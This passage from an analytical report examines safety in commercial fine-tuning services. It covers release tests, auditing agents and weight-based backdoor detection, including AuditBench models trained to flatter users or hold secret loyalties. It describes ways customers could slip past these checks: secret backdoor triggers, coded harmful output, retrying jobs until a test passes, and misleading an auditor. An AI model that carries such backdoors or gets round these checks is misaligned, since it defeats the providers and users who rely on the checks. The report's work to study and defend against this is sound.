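The May 2026 result applies much more fully to a service such as Tinker, because customers can leave the safety examples and the distance penalty out of their own training programs. Thinking Machines could still enforce a direction limit inside the functions that update the adapter, or repair a checkpoint before export. But once the customer downloads an adapter for an open-weight model, the same kinds of attack that work on TAR and SEAM can be used against those protections.

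### What providers use and what remains untested

There is little public evidence that providers use these methods. Kaczér and colleagues recommend that providers mix in selected data, since 5% more examples adds only modestly to the cost, but they don't report that any provider does so. OpenAI and Google document a related setting, beta in preference fine-tuning, but the customer chooses its value, so it is more a training option than a safeguard.

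A provider could also secretly mix in refusals or repair adapters, and customers would find this hard to detect. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, harmless training data raised the harmful-response rate to 12.4%, so any protection OpenAI applied to that job did not fully prevent the damage. The result does not show whether the damage would have been worse without such protection.

The most obvious gap in the research is the range of model sizes tested. Most of these experiments used models with between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, and Kaczér and colleagues went up to 32 billion. The one closed-weight model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and researchers tried only two repair or mixing methods on it. A frontier model may store its refusals differently and may reason at length before it answers. SafeHold and the five-token limit both protect the start of an answer, but a reasoning model might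 decide whether to comply much later. The published results also don't establish whether any of these methods preserves refusals when a customer's grader rewards harmful answers.

The other gap is that these experiments measured refusals or misaligned answers, not whether a customer could teach the model dangerous skills. Most of the methods would probably do little to prevent that. Safety examples teach the model when to refuse, and a direction limit leaves nearly every other direction free so that the model can learn customers' tasks. The general distance penalty is the exception, since it can block unfamiliar material of any kind. It stopped a model from learning arithmetic with swapped symbols, so a provider that relied on it to block dangerous skills would have to accept similar failures for honest customers.

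## Safety tests before a tuned model is released

Before anyone else uses a tuned model, the provider can test whether it refuses harmful requests. This can reveal accidental damage even if nobody knows which training examples weakened the refusals, but it is less reliable against a customer who expects the test.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft test for

OpenAI's test starts automatically and usually causes little delay. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, reproduce the log of a GPT-4o mini job in which training took about 42 minutes and the test took another 13 minutes. OpenAI blocks the model if it fails too often in any of the 13 categories, but the company's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test prompts.

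A customer whose model fails can see which categories caused the failure. OpenAI suggests drawing ideas for extra training examples from its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour. But according to a reply in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a forum thread from February 2026, OpenAI's screen may reject the training file if the customer adds harmful requests paired with refusals.

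Microsoft introduced its test in May 2024, together with fine-tuning for GPT-4. AliciaFrame (2024), in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*, gives two reasons for it: customers worried about removing safeguards by accident, and Microsoft wanted to stop people from doing so on purpose. The test uses the same safety metrics that Microsoft offers customers for checking their own applications. According to Microsoft's transparency note on those metrics, one GPT-4o model plays the attacker and another labels the severity of each answer. The result is a defect rate:

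defect rate = answers above a severity threshold / all answers

If the rate is too high, Microsoft names the categories responsible, blocks deployment and does not charge for the training run. It keeps only a record of whether the model was judged deployable.

The two companies' categories overlap, but OpenAI's cover more.

| Kind of content | OpenAI's categories | Microsoft's categories |
|---|---|---|
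| Hate and harassment | Hate; threatening hate; threatening harassment | Hate and unfairness |
| Sexual content | Sexual; sexual content involving minors | Sexual |
| Violence | Violence | Violence |
| Self-harm | Instructions; expressed intent | Self-harm |
| Help with illegal acts | Illicit | None |
| Other prohibited advice | Advice | None |
| Sensitive data | Sensitive; highly sensitive | None |
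| Prohibited ideologies | Propaganda | None |

A tuned model that explains how to commit fraud could therefore pass Microsoft's test if its answers contain no violence or other listed content. OpenAI's "illicit" category should catch it. Neither list mentions insecure code or deception, so a model with emergent misalignment might pass if it misbehaves in ways the categories do not cover.

Neither list covers skill in biology or hacking, which a provider would have to test separately by comparing the tuned model with the original. The comparison would also flag a biotechnology company's model for improving at biology, which may be what the company paid for. Someone would then have to decide whether the improvement was dangerous.

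Microsoft's metrics have gaps even within the four categories. They work best in English, and the hate metric does not cover disability, sexuality or religion. In Microsoft's own checks, the automated labels agreed well with human labels on self-harm and sexual content but less well on violence and hate. The definition of violent content includes descriptions of guns, so a hunting shop's chatbot could score badly if the labelling model overrated the severity of those descriptions. The transparency note recommends that a person review the results before anyone decides on deployment, but Microsoft's notice on fine-tuning describes an automatic block and does not mention human review.

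### How chance affects the verdict

A release test estimates a failure rate from a limited number of answers, so a safe model can fail by bad luck. Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider sends 100 prompts in each category and blocks any model with more than 5 failures. If a model's true failure rate is 2%, its chance of failing one category is

P(more than 5 failures) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.015

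where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 5, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers fail. A 1.5% risk sounds acceptable. But the model has to pass all 13 categories, and if the results are independent,

P(at least one category fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.015)¹³ ≈ 0.18

Almost one in five such models would fail. In practice the figure is lower because failures overlap. For example, a model that does badly on hate may also do badly on threatening hate.

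An unsafe model can also pass by chance. A model that fails 10% of the time in a single category would stay within the limit in about 6% of tests. If the customer could repeat the job ten times and the tests were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be about 45%. A provider can guard against this by combining the results of similar jobs from the same customer.

Retesting only the failed categories would help honest customers. In the example, the safe model's chance of being blocked would fall from 18% to about 0.3%, because it would have to fail the same category twice. The unsafe model's chance of passing would rise from 6% to 11%. Testing each category with 1,000 prompts and a limit of 50 failures would make both errors very rare. That would take 13,000 answers per model, or three times as many if the provider tests each of the three checkpoints that OpenAI saves.

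### How much safety scores vary

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a model's safety score varies with small changes to the fine-tuning. They tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of the Alpaca and Dolly datasets without safety-related questions. They ran each job for five epochs with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. Together with an additional experiment on the training data, these runs produced 150 checkpoints. They tested each checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark covering 44 categories of risk.

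Fine-tuning raised the harmful-response rate substantially for every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. An honest customer could therefore run the same job with two different seeds and pass the release test with only one of them.

The scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model several times, because a model normally chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 slightly increased the average harmful-response rate of the Llama versions but had no clear effect on Mistral. One Llama version responded to a request for abusive text about Asian students with a rebuke in one run and with the abusive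 text in another. Results varied more between runs for tuned models than for the originals, so a provider may need more test answers for a tuned model.

Most of the damage seems to come from training on answers whose content or style is unfamiliar to the model. In the additional experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that Llama had written itself. Training on these answers did far less damage, although the training procedure was the same.

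The researchers also tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. On average, the tuned versions answered fewer harmful requests than the original, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during training or while the models were in use. But one tuned version produced a death threat, and they saw nothing similar from the original. OpenAI had enabled these models after they passed its release test, so passing does not rule out rare but serious failures.

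### When the test changes or breaks

A customer can also get a different verdict because the provider's test has changed or stopped working. In October 2025, a developer wrote on OpenAI's forum that a tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety test. The developer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, using the same dataset, seed and settings, and it failed too. The data trained the model to plan data analysis. According to the reply in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this happening again, and the developer might need to wait a day or two before retrying.

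The reply did not explain the cause. A fault is more likely than one unexpected failure by chance, because other customers reported errors in the test itself. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, they describe an OpenAI test called "refusals_v3" that stopped with errors in categories such as hate and illicit content. They received the same reply, and when one of them asked for details of the fix, the person who had posted the reply had none. Another customer later said the problem continued.

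The thread from February 2026 describes a similar fault. Training finished in about 47 minutes, but the safety test hit an internal error and the job failed after three attempts over more than 40 minutes, so the customer could not use the finished model. Withholding a model when the test breaks is safer than releasing it untested. Microsoft's live filter, by contrast, lets answers through when it fails. The drawback of withholding the model is that honest customers may spend days changing a dataset that has nothing wrong with it.

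Customers also complain when the test blocks a model for its answers. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 describes a $500 job that OpenAI blocked for harassment, although the data taught the model a specialised programming language. OpenAI's support chatbot later said there had been no charge. Outsiders cannot tell whether the verdict was wrong, since harmless data can weaken refusals. The model may also have answered the test prompts in code that the grader misread, as a safety classifier did with one-letter answers in the June 2026 study of benign fine-tuning.

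A release test can block a model because of training effects that are not obvious from the training file. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*, a developer first tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 example answers without trouble. The developer then ran a preference job that paired each of the same answers with a worse one. The file passed screening, but OpenAI blocked the resulting model. The contrast between the paired answers may have pushed the model away from refusing.

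### Behaviour that appears only under particular conditions

More prompts reduce sampling error, but they do not help if the test never creates the conditions in which a model misbehaves. If those conditions occur in a share q of the kinds of prompt that the provider draws from, a test with n prompts includes them at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a tuned model misbehaves only under certain conditions, and each of the provider's test prompts has a probability q of meeting them. A test with n independent prompts then has a 1 − (1 − q)^n chance of triggering the behaviour at least once, which is about 10% when q = 0.001 and n = 100. If the provider's prompts never meet the conditions, q is zero, and the test will miss the behaviour however many prompts it uses.

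Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals in some conditions but not others. A retailer's chatbot might keep refusing harmful requests in English but not in Polish, or stop refusing only in long conversations. FAR AI's tuned GPT-4 answered harmful requests far more often when the researchers reworded them. Testing with a wider range of prompts would uncover many such failures, because they occur in conditions that ordinary users are likely to encounter.

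A deliberate backdoor is harder to find because the customer chooses the trigger and keeps it secret, so the provider would have to guess it from an enormous number of possibilities. The provider does have the customer's training file, but a release test that uses the same prompts for every model doesn't use the information in it.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent uses the training file to decide what to test. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a language model access to the training data, the original model and the tuned model. They asked it to investigate and then rate the risk from 0 to 10. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any model that scores at or above it as adversarial.

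The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, decided which tools to use and in what order. It could:

- read individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole file from other language models, so that a few bad examples among thousands would not escape notice
- send the same prompt to both models and compare the answers
- write and run short programs, for instance to decode text
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to something it had noticed in the file

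In a typical successful audit, the agent noticed an odd pattern in the examples and guessed its purpose. It then sent both models a harmful request that fitted the pattern. If the original model refused and the tuned model complied, the agent had evidence that the training had caused the change.

The researchers used OpenAI's service to create eight adversarial models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two dropped their refusals when given a particular instruction, and two communicated harmful content in a code. Of the other four, one was trained on a file in which only 1% of the examples were adversarial, one on insecure code, one on insecure code linked to a trigger, and one on number sequences written by a misaligned model. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the training files. In the rest, it flagged only examples from HelpSteer, an ordinary dataset that the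 researchers had used as filler. The tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer but none of the adversarial examples hidden among its data.

The five benign models were trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. For the adversarial models, the table gives the percentage of audits in which the agent flagged the model, at three false-positive rates.

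| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training data and both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| The same, plus the adaptable benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| The same, plus summaries and programs | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The first row is the closest to a conventional release test. At a 1% false-positive rate, the agent caught nearly three times as many adversarial models when it could adapt the benchmark to the file and use the other tools. It caught every type of attack at least some of the time, and often correctly explained what the customer intended. The model trained on number sequences was the hardest to detect because its file contained almost no clues.

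The false-positive figures are uncertain. Each set of tools was tested in 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% rate means one error, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The audits also covered only five different models. Eliminating the one error would require a higher threshold, at which the full set of tools would catch only 6.2% of adversarial audits.

Some of the benign models had real problems. The one trained on Kashmiri occasionally answered harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. The agent also gave the protein model high scores because it judged that the data contained false medical information. Sending such a report to the customer could help them fix accidental damage, but an automatic ban would punish an honest mistake. The test must also compare the tuned model with the original, because a persistent auditor can often get harmful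 answers from a model that nobody has tampered with.

An audit took several minutes and cost about $1 when the agent had access only to the training data and the two models. The average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. With this basic setup, the agent caught 20.3% of adversarial audits at a 1% false-positive rate. Using the full set of tools costs more. Egler and colleagues also gave the results of ten basic audits to another agent, which investigated further and made the final decision. This caught 49.4% with no false positives. Ten basic audits would cost about $10, or 8% of the price of the average job, not counting the final agent.

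Detection also depends on which model is the auditor. With the basic tools and a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%, somewhat fewer than Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers avoided the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material, so a provider would need an auditor exempt from such safeguards. A newer model might well catch more, but customers could also write training data to confuse or mislead the auditor. The researchers' own attempts to distract it failed, though they expect a more skilled attacker could succeed.

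### Later work on finding hidden changes

Finding a hidden behaviour is harder when the agent cannot see the training data. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could talk to a model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, the usual format for a customer's training file. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the study does not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

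A provider can also examine how training changed the weights. TRACE, which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, introduced, needs neither the training file nor any answers from the tuned model. The provider first trains several reference versions of the base model on harmful answers, and others on refusals or ordinary tasks. It averages the weight changes of the harmful versions to get C, and those of the others to get N. It then finds the non-negative numbers a and b that best fit

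customer's weight change ≈ aC + bN

and calculates the score a / (a + b). A score near 1 means that the customer's job changed the model much as harmful training does.

In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, TRACE scores almost always rose with the share of harmful examples in the training file. The researchers also trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests, one with harmful answers and the other with refusals. A randomly chosen model trained on harmful answers scored higher than a randomly chosen one trained on refusals about 99% of the time. TRACE therefore looks useful for catching openly harmful training, including jobs that got past the file screen.

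Petrowitsch and Connors (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods for finding backdoors by examining a model's weights, internal activity or outputs. The best method ranked a word that identified the backdoor among its top ten results in 11 of 12 settings. However, each type of method failed against at least one attempt to hide the backdoor.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a language model read a one-page summary of the changes to a very small model's weights. Among fully fine-tuned models, it detected 40 of 47 with backdoors and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. It found none of 48 backdoored adapters, which is a serious limitation for services that train adapters. When it was instead given the differences between the original and tuned models' predictions on six ordinary tasks, it found 41 of the 48. A backdoor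 can slightly raise the probability of the words it was trained to produce even without the trigger, so comparing probabilities can reveal a change that never appears in the model's written answers.

Bulut's reviewer also read a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The backdoor made the model write code that contacted a different web address. When the description listed this change as intended, the reviewer flagged 1 of the 47 models instead of 40. A security company with an unusual but legitimate job could benefit from explaining its purpose. But the experiment assumed the description was true, and a provider would have to decide which customers to believe.

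## Which customers may fine-tune which models

A provider that keeps a model closed to fine-tuning has no training files to screen and no tuned versions to test. This restriction prevents both kinds of damage, because customers can't train away the model's refusals or teach it new skills. It also limits honest customers more than any other restriction, because none of them gets a tuned model. Most providers compromise by letting customers in general fine-tune older or smaller models, while limiting fine-tuning of newer ones to a few customers or not offering it at all.

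### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its schedule of retirements. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

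OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the closure. A customer who quoted the company's email to customers in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. The company did explain a related decision in April 2026, when it said it was retiring a batch of older models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. The closure will reduce opportunities for misuse, but there is no evidence that OpenAI chose it for safety.

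OpenAI first offered fine-tuning in 2021, on its GPT-3 models, and later added babbage-002, davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. It never put the GPT-5 family on its public list of tunable models. Tuned versions of several older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. o4-mini had the same date, and because it was the only model on which OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI has presumably stopped offering that method. The schedule has no shutdown date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, so tuned versions of those models could outlast the fine-tuning service.

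Closing fine-tuning to new customers stops people from opening an account just to remove a model's refusals. The 60-day rule is a poorer filter because it measures activity, not trustworthiness. It excludes a tax adviser whose chatbot runs only in spring, but admits a malicious customer who keeps sending requests to an old tuned model. Neither rule affects tuned models that already exist. If one of them lost its refusals and still passed the release test, OpenAI has to rely on monitoring its use.

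### Microsoft's invitations

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own service and gives some customers more fine-tuning access than OpenAI does. Reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini is generally available. For GPT-5, Microsoft requires an invitation and tells interested customers to contact their account team. Microsoft does not explain in its guide how it chooses whom to invite.

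Invitation-only access suits reinforcement fine-tuning because the training file reveals little about what the model will learn. Before a job starts, a Microsoft employee can ask the customer what the grader rewards and why, but this helps only if Microsoft does ask. A small business without an account manager may find it harder to get an invitation. Even invited customers do not get a frontier model. The GPT-5 version they can fine-tune dates from August 2025, and OpenAI plans to retire that version from its own service on December 11, 2026.

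### Whether customers can still tune Claude

Anthropic publicly offered one model for fine-tuning, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models from many companies. Customers had to request access during the preview, which began in July 2024, and fine-tuning became generally available that November. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes how Bedrock makes a separate copy of the base model for each customer and trains that copy.

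Anthropic said in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that its tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, but the announcement included no safety results to support this. It also described how Anthropic tuned Haiku to recognise insults, threats and explicit content in forum comments, which raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. This is a good example of an honest use that a crude data screen might block.

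Official documents conflict about which Claude models customers can now fine-tune. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only Claude 3 Haiku, in its Oregon region, but the sample code in Hershey's (2024) tutorial, *Finetuning Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock*, names Claude Haiku 4.5.

AWS's retirement rules resolve most of the conflict. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, customers cannot start a new fine-tuning job on a model with "Legacy" status. Claude 3 Haiku became Legacy in Oregon on March 10, 2026, and AWS withdrew it there on September 10. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, six other regions kept the model until November 13 or 27, but the list of tunable models included none of those regions.

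Claude Haiku 4.5 is not on AWS's list. The tutorial dates from August 2024, before that model existed, so someone probably replaced an outdated model name in its code with Haiku 4.5 without checking whether customers could fine-tune it. Therefore, no Claude model appears to be open to new fine-tuning jobs in December 2026, unless Anthropic has made private arrangements.

Under the Legacy rule, customers also cannot start new jobs on any Llama model on that AWS list, because the last of them became Legacy on September 30. The only language models on the list still open to new jobs are Amazon's own Nova models.

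The table shows who can start a new job on each provider's closed-weight models.

| Provider | Who can start a job | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Existing customers who have used a tuned model in the past 60 days, until January 6, 2027 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |
| Microsoft, reinforcement | Customers in general | o4-mini |
| Microsoft, reinforcement | Invited customers | GPT-5 |
| Anthropic, through AWS | Apparently nobody | Formerly Claude 3 Haiku |
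| Amazon | AWS customers | Nova |
| Google | Google Cloud customers | Gemini 2.5 models |

### How Amazon relaxes Nova's safeguards

Some honest customers need a model that refuses less. A security company may want realistic phishing emails for staff training, and a legal team may have to summarise violent evidence. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (October 2025) announced an option for them. If Amazon approves the customer's business use, Amazon itself relaxes selected safeguards.

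AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* divides the adjustable safeguards into four areas:

- safety, which covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances
- sensitive content, such as profanity, nudity and bullying
- fairness, which concerns bias and culture
- security, which covers malware and malicious content

Customers can have security relaxed on its own, the other three together, or all four, but no other combination. Protections against harm to children and breaches of privacy always stay on.

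To relax Nova's restrictions in a given area, Amazon has to change both the model's refusals and the separate filter on its output. AWS's *Teaching models to forget* explains how the company changes the refusals by training an adapter. Amazon collects prompts in that area and generates a refusal and a useful reply to each. It then uses a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind OpenAI's preference fine-tuning, with the useful reply marked as better. Amazon calls this reverse DPO because Nova's original safety training had favoured the refusal.

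An older method, negative preference optimisation, uses only the refusal. It pushes the refusal's probability down without showing the model what to write instead.

In Amazon's tests, the model trained with reverse DPO ranked nearly all the pairs in the new order after about 30 steps. The older method made little progress, which Amazon attributes to the strength of Nova's safety training. But that training broke down quickly with the reversed pairs, much as refusals did in the experiments on open-weight models.

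The next table gives the percentage of test prompts that Nova 2 Lite refused before and after this training.

| Test prompts | Original model | Relaxed model |
|---|---|---|
| Written by red teams | 98.1 | 47.0 |
| Fairness | 51.8 | 23.8 |
| Safety | 86.5 | 32.8 |
| Security | 91.6 | 45.7 |
| Sensitive content | 79.0 | 33.6 |

Scores for following instructions, mathematics and programming fell by only 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, which is further evidence that an adapter can change how often a model refuses to answer while leaving its skills almost intact.

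Amazon presents the lower refusal rates as a reduction in wrongly blocked requests, but the figures do not separate these from requests the model should refuse. The relaxed model refused fewer than half of the prompts that red teams wrote to provoke harmful answers. It may suit a vetted security company but would be a bad choice for a public chatbot.

It is also unclear how selective the training is. AWS says that the model behaves identically to the original outside the areas relaxed for the customer. The published results show refusals falling in all four areas, but they don't include a version with only security relaxed. Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal depend on different but overlapping directions in a model's activity, so relaxing one kind could weaken others. If that happens in Nova, the output filter still covers the areas that Amazon has not approved. The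 filter may therefore do as much as the adapter to limit the relaxation to approved areas.

Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, Amazon controls how the model changes. It selects the prompts, generates both answers, trains the adapter and adjusts the filter to match. The customer gets a finished adapter to run in Bedrock, so Amazon knows which customers have a relaxed model and what they asked for. Someone who uploads harmful examples to an ordinary service decides alone to relax the model, and the training may weaken refusals on subjects that no provider would agree to relax.

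A route like this could have helped the developer whose therapy data OpenAI rejected, or the Microsoft customer who needed violent examples for a classifier. But it depends on Amazon approving the right customers, and AWS publishes no criteria for an acceptable business use.

Customers can also avoid the approval process. AWS lets them run their own preference training on Nova through SageMaker, its machine-learning platform, and suggests its ready-made recipes as a starting point for "custom unlearning experiments". They can use AWS's service to run supervised fine-tuning, either with an adapter or on all parameters, and import the result into Bedrock. Approval therefore protects Nova's refusals only if AWS has good safeguards on these jobs too. The output filter should stay at its normal setting for unapproved customers, which would limit what they gain.

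### The open-weight objection

An attacker can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without permission. If that model is as useful as a closed one, restrictions on fine-tuning services burden honest customers and do little to stop the attacker. This objection does not apply to accidental damage, because a retailer whose chatbot loses its refusals by accident would not have sought out another model to remove them. For deliberate misuse, the strength of the objection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones and what the attacker wants to do.

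Open-weight models now lag closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored models on an index that combines many benchmarks, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, lagged by 177 days.

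Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI.

These comparisons use the best closed models available to customers, but most of the closed models that customers can fine-tune are much older. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost certainly more capable. Someone who wants a powerful tuned model would therefore do better with open weights than with OpenAI's service, so the objection is strong against restrictions on models like GPT-4.1.

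The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is still expensive to run. It is an upgrade of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model of that size needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, roughly as much as ten H200 processors have, and training needs more. A well-funded group can rent the hardware, and other attackers can fine-tune a smaller model, perhaps through a service such as Tinker.

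### What harmful tuning added to gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested how much a capable attacker could gain by fine-tuning it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, then fine-tuned it for biology and hacking.

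For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. The model improved substantially on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web, but it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, the company's closed model at the time, by one point on one benchmark and did worse on the rest. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

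The hacking training achieved less. After training on 264 practice challenges from security competitions, the model scored only slightly higher on a separate set of professional-level challenges, within the margin of error. Without hints, every model tested failed all the exercises in simulated computer networks. The tuned model mostly made general mistakes, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which more hacking data would probably not have fixed.

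Most of a tuned model's dangerous ability therefore came from the base model. If that holds for newer models, it is another reason to restrict which models customers may tune. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have gained more.

The study gave OpenAI some reason to think that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, because o3 was generally stronger and other open-weight models already came close on most biology tests. But those results are not enough to dismiss the objection today. The researchers warned that a series of small advances in open-weight models could eventually reach dangerous levels without any single release looking like a big step.

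### Kimi and the narrowing gap in hacking

Government tests in July 2026 found a large gap in hacking ability between the best open-weight and closed models. The British and American institutes that test AI models gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model, 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

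The institutes turned off the American models' external safeguards for these tests, so the gap shows what such safeguards hold back. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so an attacker would not have needed to remove its refusals for these tasks by fine-tuning, and no restriction on a fine-tuning service could have helped.

Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. This targets the model's skill at cyberattacks rather than its willingness to help with them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

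The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the upgrade as a whole still made Kimi far better at hacking. An attacker could instead use V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from Moonshot's Chinese rival DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% when Moonshot tested it. Someone could also try to restore the missing skill by tuning Kimi on the kind of material Moonshot left out, but Moonshot's figures do not show how hard that would be.

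OpenAI had tried something similar with gpt-oss by roughly halving the biology in several of its training datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had the full amount and was similar in general ability. Moonshot's comparison is better controlled because it used two versions of the same model. The removal had a measurable but modest effect in that comparison.

By December 2026, open-weight models had become as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six months earlier. Britain's AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi matched Anthropic's June 2026 model in three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and it concludes that this gap has broadly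 held since then.

The best reply to the objection is that the strongest closed models would still give an attacker more than open-weight models do. Without refusals, Claude Fable 5.2 would be more capable than any model available for download, and blocking fine-tuning keeps that extra capability from attackers. The benefit lasts only until open-weight models catch up, but software companies can use those months to find and fix flaws. Providers can maintain the lead by applying the same restriction to each new model. The case for restricting older models is much weaker, and the burden on honest customers should count for more there.

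### When EU law treats a customer as a provider

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. A customer who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the indicative threshold for this as a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

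Customers of a closed-weight service will rarely know how much computing power the provider used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For the most powerful models, which are presumed under the Act to pose "systemic risk", this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A customer who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification.

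Adapter tuning normally comes nowhere near this. Training a full model takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, while training an adapter takes about 4, because the service does not have to calculate updates for the frozen weights. As a rough estimate,

share of original computing power ≈ (4 × customer's tokens) / (6 × original training tokens)

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. A customer who tuned it for three epochs on 100 million tokens of laboratory records, a large job by most standards, would use about 0.0013% of the computing power used in the original training. The threshold is 25,000 times higher, and a customer training an adapter would need about 7.5 trillion tokens to reach it. A reinforcement learning run can come closer because the model also has to write many answers for each update, but reaching the threshold would take a budget like the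 one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

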